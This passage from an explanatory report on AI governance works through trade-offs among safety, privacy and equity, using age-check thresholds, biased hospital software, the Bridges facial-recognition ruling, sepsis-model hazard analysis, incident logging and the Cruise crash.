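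The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would have revealed little wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. Correcting for this disparity would have raised the proportion of qualifying patients who were Black from 18% to 47%. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and with it the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, was 84% lower.

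The new target made the programme both fairer and better at finding the sickest people, which was its purpose. Some patients were still worse off, because a programme with limited places that admits more Black patients must turn away some white patients. Those patients were less ill than the ones who replaced them, so they have weak grounds for complaint, but a hospital should expect complaints.

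Better technology or conditions can also help everyone, without requiring one group to give up safety for another, though these remedies cost money. The detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed 63% of children at night but 41% by day, and the gap between children and adults was also slightly smaller by day. Better night cameras or street lighting might reduce both the danger and the inequality. More training images of children may help as well, since children made up only 3% of the people labelled by age in the test images. The Home Office says it has bought a new face-matching algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups.

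Developers should look for improvements of this kind before they say a gap is necessary for safety. Finding them usually requires data about who belongs to which group, which raises privacy problems.

### Fairness from first plan to last update

Many teams check fairness once, just before release. *Fair by design* argues that this is too late, because by then the team has already chosen the problem, the data and the target. Its example is a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The argument that this tool is fair needs claims about each phase of its life, which might include:

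| Phase | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Patients and clinicians helped to define the problem | Records of meetings, and of what changed as a result |
| Development | The team chose a suitable fairness measure, and the tool meets it | Reasons for the choice, error rates by group |
| Deployment | The tool remains fair in use | Monitoring by group, a log of updates and changed settings |

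Choices made in the early stages of developing the diabetes tool could favour patients who see a doctor regularly. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 measurements that clinicians had recorded most often. Both choices are reasonable, but if people with poor access to care are missing from the data, equal error rates among the remaining patients don't show how well the tool works for them. A fairness argument should therefore include a comparison of the patients the developers kept with those they left out.

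*Fair by design* also discusses fairness to clinicians, who may lose skills by relying on the tool. Its argument therefore extends beyond the person who receives the prediction, as does the justice argument in PRAISE, which applies to a whole service.

The weakness of this approach is that a team can present evidence about its process in place of evidence about results. Minutes can prove that a diverse group met, but not that anyone listened or that the tool treats patients better because of the meeting. *Fair by design* offers its map of claims as a proof of concept and does not test whether teams that use it build fairer tools.

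Continuing the argument after release would still have been useful in the police case. The higher threshold of 2024 was a control against bias, so a fairness case would have listed it as evidence. When the chiefs' council reversed the increase a month later, the fairness claim would have lost its support, and someone would have had to withdraw it or explain publicly why the lower threshold was acceptable.

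## How should a conflict between the three be settled?

Some conflicts between safety, privacy and equity disappear when someone finds a better option. Age checks are a good test case because they involve all three. Operators of adult websites want to keep children out, adults would rather not hand over their passports, and software that estimates age from faces makes larger errors for some groups than for others.

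Suppose the site takes a selfie of each visitor and estimates their age. The estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. If the site let in everyone with an estimate of 18 or over, it would let in a quarter of 16-year-olds. It therefore sets the threshold at 22 and asks anyone with a lower estimate for identity papers. A 16-year-old now gets in without papers only when the estimate is at least 6 years too high, which happens 2.3% of the time. But 75% of 20-year-olds, who are allowed to use the site, must show their papers.

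### Ruling out the worse options

The site could move the threshold, or it could buy better software with a standard deviation of 2 years:

| Software and threshold | 16-year-olds let through | 20-year-olds sent to show papers |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 22 | 2.3% | 75% |
| Old, 24 | 0.4% | 91% |
| New, 20 | 2.3% | 50% |
| New, 21 | 0.6% | 69% |
| New, 22 | 0.1% | 84% |

An option is Pareto-efficient if no other available option is better in one respect without being worse in another. The old software set at 22 is not efficient, because the new software set at 21 lets in fewer 16-year-olds and asks fewer 20-year-olds for papers. The old software set at 24 is not efficient either, because the new software set at 22 is better in both respects. All three settings of the new software are efficient, and only a choice among efficient options involves a trade-off. A site that kept the old software couldn't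 honestly claim that all its paper checks were needed to protect children.

Whether the old software is efficient depends on what the comparison includes. If the new software stored everyone's selfie, it would no longer be better in every respect, and the old software might be efficient.

How to settle a conflict also depends on which options people have considered, because an option can be efficient among those and still be worse than one nobody has proposed. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, compare three fleets of driverless electric vehicles that an imaginary city might buy to replace its diesel buses. Eight-seat shuttles rank first for safety and suit large families, but people travelling alone would have to share with strangers, and the bus drivers would lose their jobs. No fleet beats the others on every count. McDermid and colleagues suggest adding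 some small cars to the shuttles, retraining the drivers and letting disabled residents drive into the centre as before.

### Is the trade-off in the model or in the world?

Now suppose that the site keeps the old software, and that its standard deviation is 4 years for one group, perhaps because the training photographs included few of its members. With the threshold at 22, the site lets in 6.7% of that group's 16-year-olds, nearly three times the rate for everyone else. It could raise the threshold to 24 for that group alone, or for everybody:

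| Threshold | Most people: 16-year-olds let through | Most people: 20-year-olds sent to show papers | Second group: 16-year-olds let through | Second group: 20-year-olds sent to show papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 for all | 2.3% | 75% | 6.7% | 69% |
| 22, and 24 for the second group | 2.3% | 75% | 2.3% | 84% |
| 24 for all | 0.4% | 91% | 2.3% | 84% |

Each row is worse than the others in some respect. Separate thresholds protect 16-year-olds equally, but they burden one group's adults more, and the site would have to know or guess each visitor's group.

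It is tempting to conclude that protecting children conflicts with treating adults equally, and that somebody must now rank the two. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues against reading conflicts between values directly off the behaviour of a model. He discusses two much-studied trade-offs, between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability (how well people can understand a model). Both rest on a simple piece of mathematics. A developer chooses the model h with the smallest prediction error L(h) from a set of possible models H. A fairness requirement limits the choice to a smaller set C inside H, and the best model in C can't have a smaller error than the best in H:

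min L(h) over C ≥ min L(h) over H

This guarantees only that fairness will not improve measured accuracy. Fairness may not lower it either, because many models are often about equally accurate, and some of them may already be in C. When accuracy does fall, the model gets worse at predicting the labels in a dataset. Fazelpour gives three reasons why this may not be a loss of anything people value.

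First, the measure may be a poor stand-in for the value. For example, American hospital software became both fairer and more effective once it stopped predicting costs alone. Second, the model is usually only part of the process. Doctors may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model if they can tell when to distrust it. Third, effects change over time, in either direction. An update that makes a model more accurate overall can introduce errors in the cases where its users had learned to rely on it. Equalising loan approvals can hurt the group it was meant to help if people borrow money they can't repay and their credit records suffer.

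All three reasons apply to the age check. Developers often advertise their average error, but the site needs to know how often the software greatly overestimates a teenager's age. An algorithm can rank well on one measure and much lower on the other. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark Shufti makes debut*, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average error for West African faces in February 2026, but ranked only 25th on false positives for ages 17 to 22.

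The second step of the check, which asks for identity papers, may matter more for equity than the camera does. Suppose 20% of 20-year-olds in the second group have no identity papers, compared with 5% of other 20-year-olds. With a threshold of 22 for everyone, the site locks out about 14% of 20-year-olds in the second group and 4% of the others. Raising the second group's threshold to 24 increases its figure to 17%. If the site also accepted confirmation from a bank or a phone company, and only 5% of the second group could provide neither papers nor confirmation, the figure would fall to 4%. In this example, raising the threshold changes the second group's lockout rate by 3 percentage points, while accepting alternatives to papers changes it by nearly 13.

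Over time, teenagers will learn to use an older sibling's face or find a site that doesn't check. A higher threshold may then protect fewer of them than the table indicates, while adults still lose just as much privacy.

A real conflict remains. If the software estimates that a 16-year-old and a 20-year-old are both 19, the site needs more information to tell them apart, and collecting it means some loss of privacy. Fazelpour accepts that such conflicts exist and that his approach reveals new ones. He shows that a trade-off inside a model can mislead, but not how often. A company could also abuse his argument by promising a better design later and refusing to choose now, so a search for better options needs a deadline.

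### What tests on real faces found

The Australian government commissioned a large trial of age checks before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports about 28,000 tests of face images, mostly from schools. For people aged 18 to 20, the average error was about 2.4 years. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, that corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 years, as in the example.

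The estimates for younger teenagers, however, do not seem to have been right on average. These are the combined results of six providers when the software had to decide whether someone was at least 16:

| True age | Passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

With a plain threshold of 16, software that was right on average would pass fewer than half of 15-year-olds. The table also leaves out two providers that did consistently badly. The Scheme's answer is a buffer, such as requiring an estimated age of 19. That would keep out more 15-year-olds, but it would also send many more 16-year-olds, who often have no ID, to a second check.

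The Scheme's text is sometimes more favourable than its data. It describes a limit of 13 as reliably keeping out 11- and 12-year-olds, but its table for that limit shows 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds getting through.

On fairness, the trial found an average error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 for those with the darkest. The Scheme judged this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for job discrimination, which it adapted to allow each group's error to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the average. But small differences in average error become large ones at the extremes. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, a threshold of 22 would let through about 3.0% of 16-year-olds with the lightest skin and 5.6% of those with the darkest. This gap passes the rule, but it would nearly double the share of these children let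 in. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trials statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports on a challenge to the trial's conclusion. The Scheme itself recommends comparing false positives by skin tone, and admits that it tested too few First Nations people to draw firm conclusions about them. First Nations people are also less likely than others to hold official papers, so both steps of the check may fail them.

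America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs larger tests, which let buyers compare algorithms. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a rule under which a shop or website accepts anyone estimated at 25 or over and checks everyone else further. In results updated to August 2025, one of the strongest algorithms, from Idemia, passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds in photographs from immigration offices but sent 90% of 20-year-olds to a further check. The weakest algorithm passed 52% of 17-year-olds.

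Those figures are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth. Another strong algorithm, from Regula, passed 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and no boys of that age born in Eastern Europe. Raising its threshold from 25 to 28 would cut the average share of 17-year-olds it passes from 2.4% to 0.5%, but would raise the share of 20-year-olds facing a further check from 88% to 97%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and gaps between groups were smaller among the newest algorithms in May 2026.

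Chatbot companies can estimate age without analysing a face. OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as when a person is active and how they use the product. An adult wrongly treated as a teenager can correct the mistake with a selfie or identity document. NIST's face tests don't measure the accuracy of such predictions. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the software recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. A third of flagged users would then be adults. Their access would be restricted, which is milder than being locked out, but the software has to analyse everyone's behaviour, including that of adults it never flags.

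### Four ways to choose a threshold

Suppose 1,000 16-year-olds and 10,000 20-year-olds visit the adult site each month, and the site has only the old software. The last column of the table below shows how many extra 20-year-olds must show documents for each extra 16-year-old the site keeps out, compared with the row above.

| Threshold | 16-year-olds let through | 20-year-olds sent to show papers | Extra paper checks per 16-year-old kept out |
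|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 252 | 2,525 | |
| 20 | 91 | 5,000 | 15 |
| 22 | 23 | 7,475 | 36 |
| 24 | 4 | 9,088 | 85 |
| 26 | 0.4 | 9,772 | 201 |

A cost-benefit analysis puts both effects on one scale. If keeping out one 16-year-old is worth 50 paper checks, the site should raise the threshold to 22 but not to 24. The calculation is clear, and anybody who disagrees can say which number they would change. However, the figure of 50 cannot be measured, though it should presumably be higher for a site that sells knives than for one that shows films with swearing.

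The calculation also ignores who bears the burden. For the group with a standard deviation of 4 years, raising the threshold from 22 to 24 adds only 34 paper checks for each additional 16-year-old kept out, so the same figure of 50 leads to a higher threshold for that group. Unless someone adds it, the calculation also leaves out the harm of sorting visitors by ethnicity to apply that threshold.

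The British test of "as low as reasonably practicable" favours safety, because an operator may refuse a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law sets no fixed ratio. If "grossly" meant three times the benefit, the site would have to accept up to 150 paper checks per 16-year-old, and the threshold would rise to 24. Favouring safety in this way makes sense when a company creates a risk and pays to reduce it. In the age check, 20-year-olds lose privacy although they didn't create the risk. The argument for requiring gross disproportion is therefore weaker here, except for costs that the site itself bears, such as buying the better software.

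Another rule gives one value fixed priority over the others. If child safety always comes first, a cutoff of 26 beats 24 and 30 beats 26, until nearly every adult has to show papers to keep out, on average, a tiny fraction of one teenager. Always putting privacy first would prevent the site from checking anyone. Priority works better as a set of limits. Australia's law, for example, bars platforms from making a government identity document the only way to prove age. McDermid and colleagues also use limits in their fleet example, where a cap of 50 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre would rule out the fleet that includes buses before anyone weighed its merits. Such limits protect people whose interests a large total would otherwise outweigh, but somebody still has to choose among the remaining options.

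Human rights law uses a proportionality test instead. British courts ask four questions about a measure that limits a right:

- Is its aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
- Does the measure actually help to achieve the aim?
- Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it without unacceptably compromising the aim?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the people it affects and the community?

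Keeping children off an adult site easily passes the first question, and the age check probably passes the second, even though some children may get past it using someone else's face. Much depends on the third question. If a separate company could check a visitor's ID and tell the site only that the visitor is over 18, then making people show ID to the site itself is hard to justify. The third question resembles the search for Pareto-efficient options, but it is more demanding because it can require a less intrusive check that works slightly less well. Only the last question requires a judgement about how much privacy to give up for how much safety, and the test has no formula for making it.

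### The Bridges ruling

In 2017 and 2018 South Wales Police scanned crowds with cameras that compared each face with a watchlist and deleted the data of people who didn't match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had scanned him while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. He took the force to court and lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020.

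Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers argued that the court should count the intrusion on everybody the cameras had scanned, perhaps 500,000 people. The judges replied that the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not become weightier because others had experienced it too. They said the balance was a matter of judgement rather than multiplication. A cost-benefit analysis would involve the multiplication they rejected. On this point the ruling seems too lenient to mass surveillance, since a system that intrudes slightly on everyone may change how a whole city uses its streets even if no single person has much to complain about.

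The police lost for other reasons. Their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no adequate legal basis. Their data protection assessment was deficient as a result. The public sector equality duty also required them to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and they had not done so. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, which the judges found commercially understandable, but they held that this did not relieve the police of their duty to check.

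The court required the police to have clear rules for facial recognition and to look for bias before anyone could accept the balance they had struck. It did not find that the software was biased or that the police must stop using it. For an age check imposed by law, the equivalent requirements would be a published threshold and error rates for each group. Human rights law binds public bodies but generally not private websites, so a company that adopted the same check voluntarily would mainly be answerable under data protection law.

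### Who should decide?

Engineers can show which options are efficient, but that doesn't give them the authority to choose one. Hanaoka and colleagues decline to recommend thresholds because these differ between uses and countries. The organisers of the Age Assurance Technology Trial likewise left policymakers to decide whether age limits should apply and how to enforce them. McDermid and colleagues think it is too much to expect engineers to be competent in and responsible for all the values at stake. They want governments to set limits, managers to choose designs within them, and engineers to supply the information.

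In practice, engineers often settle the conflict. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that some websites were unsure how to adjust the software's settings, and that some systems returned only yes or no, without the estimate's uncertainty. In such cases, the vendor's default setting determines how many adults have to show identity documents.

Regulators are better placed, because they can set one threshold for a whole industry and they answer to elected politicians. But they rely on evidence from others, and public accounts of that evidence can differ from the original findings. The main report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial is neutral on policy, and the organisers said they could not give privacy or security clearance to all 48 participants. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* announced that the trial had found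 the technology effective in protecting young Australians from explicit content, but the trial measured how often software guesses an age correctly, which can't show whether it protects them.

Courts are more independent, but they act only when somebody sues. Bridges got his final ruling more than two and a half years after the first scan. Judges also tend to look more closely at how an authority reached its decision than at the balance it struck.

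The remaining candidates are the people affected. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that developers need them because words such as "safe" are vague and no formula can make them precise, just as nobody can say which grain of sand has to go before a heap stops being a heap. Some people think a precise boundary exists but we don't know where it is, which encourages engineers to infer what people want from their behaviour. Others think values differ too deeply for one definition to suit everyone, which encourages critics to reject some systems outright. Still others think a word means whatever a community agrees it means, which encourages standards bodies to settle on official measures of fairness. Dobbe and colleagues regard each view as a partial answer that favours one kind of feedback and neglects the rest.

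For the age check, the law draws a sharp line at 18, but no such line separates what is safe for a 16-year-old from what isn't. A violent film and frank advice about contraception may both be "adult content", and parents will disagree about each. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. If thresholds of 22 and 24 were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one would make it better than the other. But people who are torn between protecting teenagers and sparing adults will probably still be torn if the paper check becomes ten seconds faster under one of them.

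In such cases, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give people a way to object both before and after the definition of safety is fixed. People should have "voice", a real chance to change the system, and "exit", a way to leave it without being punished. If people can't agree, not building the system should remain an option.

A parliament typically chooses the age limit but leaves others to set the threshold, the acceptable gap between groups and the alternative to papers. Those choices determine who bears the burden, so the objection that an elected parliament has already deliberated, as is its job, answers only part of the argument.

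### What happens when people take part

Dobbe and colleagues offer a framework but don't test it. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can handle such questions. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) ran two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days, on how to trade accuracy against explanations in AI systems. The jurors favoured accuracy in the medical cases but gave explanations equal or greater weight in the others. They therefore distinguished between uses, which a fixed priority for one value would not allow. But the organisers had already framed the trade-off as a choice among three systems, and Fazelpour's argument suggests that the jurors should also have been able to ask why there was no fourth.

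Participation in real projects is often more limited than this. The researchers who assessed the telephone assistant Dora, for instance, reached their interim conclusions before any patient representatives had joined. Fazelpour warns that participation can also delay decisions, divide a group and even make its decisions worse.

Delay also harms children. While a panel debates whether the threshold should be 22 or 24, the site may be using 18, which lets through eleven times as many 16-year-olds as 22 does. A provisional threshold would give children some protection in the meantime, and an expiry date would prevent the company from keeping it permanently.

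Capture is harder to prevent. The organisation that ran the Australian trial also certifies age-check products, so it has an interest in the industry's growth. According to the Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group critical of the trial, some members of a group involved in approving the report resigned in protest, and the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer. This account is partisan, but the weakness it describes is common. When the organisers choose the participants and can publish without those who leave, a resignation may put little pressure on them. Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban* had earlier reported that the trial itself found "concerning evidence" of some providers seeking too much personal information, so the organisers were willing to publish some unwelcome findings.

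A panel would be faster and harder to capture if its job were narrower and its decisions carried more weight. It could decide how many adults may be asked for papers to keep one 16-year-old out, and how large a gap between groups is tolerable, without having to set the threshold or understand the software. An independent body would choose the members by lot, and the regulator would have to adopt their answers or publish its reasons for refusing. Engineers could then recalculate the threshold whenever the software improved, without reconvening the panel. Dobbe and colleagues would presumably add that the members must be free to reject the question, for example by asking why the site needs anyone's papers at all.

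## What records let a harm be traced to its causes?

An AI system will sometimes hurt people, whoever sets its limits. Finding out why depends on records kept before anyone knew they would matter. Design records let an engineer trace forward from a hazard to the requirement meant to control it, and then to the training data, the model and the tests. After an incident, investigators can use operating records to work back to what the system did and the choices behind it.

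A company can keep good design files but very poor operating logs, or the reverse. Tracing a harmful dose to its causes takes both, because the log shows which dose the software recommended and when, while the design file shows whether anyone had considered the danger.

### From a hazard to a term in an equation

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, followed one clinical hazard through to the training of a model. The model is closely related to AI Clinician and also recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the decisions that earn the highest total reward. The largest reward was for patients still alive after 90 days.

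Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant examined how each step of the treatment process could go wrong. One of the six hazards they found was a sudden change in vasopressor dose. Doctors change these doses gradually because the drugs act within minutes. A sharp drop can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and a nurse's arithmetic error. Five concerned the design of the model, such as unsuitable training data or a training objective that did not discourage dangerous behaviour.

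The team then checked the model against the records of 2,160 patients. The team counted a change as sudden if two consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians had made at least one such change for 3% of the patients, while the model recommended at least one for 35%.

Jia and colleagues made two alterations. They gave the model a new input, the change from the patient's previous dose, and they added a term to the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

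λ₂ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the recommended dose minus the previous one. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess, and λ₂ sets its weight relative to the model's other objectives. After retraining, the share of patients with a sudden change fell to 8%. The penalty may not explain the whole drop, because the team tested both modifications together.

Because the whole chain is documented, a reader can find its few weak links. One is the requirement that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues consider this requirement met, although 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate. A numerical limit would have made clear whether it was.

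The threshold is also odd. The model chose among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a jump between the lowest and the highest exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 comes to 0.746, so neither the penalty nor the 8% figure counts it, though it can hardly be much safer for the patient. (The recommendations did become smoother overall.)

The safer model also had a lower estimated reward than the original. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) used old records to estimate an average reward of 10.9 for the original model, 8.07 for the modified one and 7.16 for the clinicians. Anyone who later asks why the hospital didn't use the higher-scoring model can find the reason in the hazard analysis.

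### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives this kind of chain a standard form. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. The sepsis study fits them roughly as follows:

| AMLAS stage | Link in the sepsis study |
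|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The model must not contribute to sudden dose changes |
| 2. Model requirements | Sudden changes must be close to clinicians' practice |
| 3. Data | Patients who meet a recognised definition of sepsis |
| 4. Training | The new input and the penalty |
| 5. Verification | The share of patients with a change above 0.75 |
| 6. Deployment | Planned only: a doctor makes the final decision |

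In the step from the first stage to the second, a safety concern becomes something a developer can measure. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. That requirement would apply to any technology. For a neural network that draws boxes around people, it becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

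Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument and its evidence, and after a failed test developers return to the training, the data or even the requirement. AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, so it is slightly awkward to apply to reinforcement learning. It also assumes that engineers have correctly worked out what the wider system needs from the model. The safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption, for example through the system safety module of BIG.

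*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, also requires that the data used for verification not influence training in any way. The sepsis study falls a little short of this because it measured the improvement in the same 2,160 patients in whom the researchers had discovered the sudden changes. They probably learned too little from those patients to distort the result much, but a new group of patients would have provided better evidence.

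Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to AI Clinician. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving a patient with very low blood pressure no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Clinicians had made one of the four at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the training data. The original AI Clinician made 6% fewer, and a version retrained with a 30-point penalty for each made 12% fewer. Festor and colleagues state that they found the figure of 30 by trial and error, which is useful to record because an investigator might otherwise look for a clinical reason for it.

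### What to record on the night

Now suppose that a hospital uses such a model, and one night a patient's vasopressor dose drops sharply and her blood pressure collapses. The design file offers 19 possible causes. To choose among them, an investigator needs records from that night:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the ward was running the model with the penalty or an older one |
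| Inputs | Whether the model received this patient's readings, in the right units |
| Outputs | What dose it recommended, and with what warnings |
| Configuration | Which thresholds, filters and instructions were in force |
| Tool calls | What the software looked up or ordered in other systems, and what came back |
| Human actions | What the doctor saw, decided and changed |
| Time stamps | Whether the doctor decided before or after seeing the recommendation |

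The row on human actions is the easiest to neglect. In Jia and colleagues' planned workflow, the doctor writes down a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, then makes a final decision. They chose this order to study how much the model influences doctors, but recording both doses would also help an investigator. If the doctor first wrote 0.27, the model recommended 0 and the doctor then ordered 0, the software very likely changed the doctor's mind.

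Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, treat this kind of record keeping as a requirement of a transparent system, along with documentation of design decisions. But a log is weak evidence if the company that might be at fault can edit it. One protection is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and from the hash before it:

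hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody changed an entry afterwards, not that the entry was true or that nobody switched off the log.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, need much longer records. A hospital agent might respond to one request by reading a patient's notes, searching a drug guideline, asking a second agent to calculate the dose and sending an order to the pharmacy. If the dose is wrong, the error may have come from any of these steps. The log has to link every step to the original request and record what each agent had permission to do and who gave that permission. It should also include a copy of the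 guideline page, because the page may have changed by the time an investigator reads it.

Many products also run on a model that another company hosts. The provider can change the model, its filters or its hidden instructions while the product name stays the same, so a log that records only the name may not identify what was running. Customers can reduce the problem by using a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one. They should still save the exact output, since the same model can answer the same question differently the next time, and the provider may retire the version before anyone tries to retest it.

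### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told the authorities.

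The car's own data made a detailed backward trace possible. Exponent found that the car had started braking 0.25 seconds before it hit the woman, and would have had to start at least 0.78 seconds before to avoid her. A reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would not have driven on afterwards, and Exponent could reconstruct why the car did:

- The software misjudged where she was and classified the crash as a side collision.
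- This led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
- It was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.
- It stopped again only after her body had held back one of its wheels, which the software treated as a fault.

Each of these gives engineers something to fix. Outsiders can't trace the causes much further, because Cruise redacted much of the software's design from the published version and Exponent didn't have time to assess all of it.

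The company's records of its own conduct are more damaging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in an internal channel of 77 employees that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. Yet press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

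In a video call with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Cruise employees gave a spoken summary that omitted the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical trouble kept that part from playing. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although NHTSA's rules required a description of what happened after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the account in its ten-day report. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Cruise's 30-day report did mention the dragging.

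California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and to report to prosecutors every year under a three-year agreement. NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to radio station KSFO.

It is harder to trace whether anyone meant to deceive the regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But its clients were Cruise and its owner General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Companies sometimes accept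 such terms to avoid a trial, but the admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion.

Quinn Emanuel also found gaps in the logs. They recorded which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether those employees had looked at the photographs showing that the car had moved. Cruise's records were detailed enough to reconstruct the car's movements to a fraction of a second, but not to determine conclusively which video the company had shown to the Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the incident.

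The company already had the relevant facts, so more detailed logs would not have prevented the false report. A rule requiring raw crash data to go straight to the regulator would have helped more, because the regulator would not have had to rely on what employees chose to mention.

### Where the trail goes cold

Cruise ran its own cars and held their data, but the hospital in the sepsis example may have bought its tool from a vendor that adapted another company's model. A third company may have labelled the records used to train that model. Each organization may keep excellent logs of its own part but have no duty to show them to the others.

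Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can no longer see who contributed to its system. The hospital knows its vendor but perhaps not the labelling firm. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and in *The AI Safety Paradox* they call this opacity "a structural barrier to safety". They argue that explaining a system's output to its user can't make up for secrecy earlier in the chain. That is clearly right for some causes. An explanation that the model relied on a patient's blood pressure would not reveal that the labelling firm had mixed up two units of measurement.

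Some investigations can stop early. If a kinked tube caused the harm, nobody needs to find the labelling firm. For other cases, the hospital's contract could require the vendor to announce changes, keep old versions and open its logs after a serious incident. The vendor would then need the same commitments from its own suppliers, but a small vendor has little power to get them from a large AI developer, and regulators are better placed to require them.

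Complete logs from every supplier might still not explain the model's decision. Exponent could explain the second movement of the Cruise car partly because the software had recorded an intermediate judgement, "side collision", and had a set response to it. If a single neural network had turned camera images directly into steering and acceleration, the log might have shown that the car moved but little about why.

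Researchers can approximate a model's reasons. Jia and colleagues trained a simpler model to predict whether the sepsis model would give any vasopressor, and found that a score for organ failure mattered most. This is reassuring about the model in general, but it doesn't explain the size of one patient's dose on a particular night. They also point out that hospital records show what clinicians did but not necessarily what they were thinking, so human decisions can be hard to explain too. Investigators should keep any reasoning a language model writes out, though it may omit what drove the answer.

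A better test is to run the same version of the model again with one input changed. If the recommended dose returns to normal once the investigator corrects a faulty blood pressure reading, that reading probably caused the error. The test requires the exact inputs and a working copy of the old model, so suppliers have another reason to keep them.

### How long to keep the logs

The EU's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems, though the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties. Such a system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must also keep the technical documentation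 for ten years after putting the system on the market.

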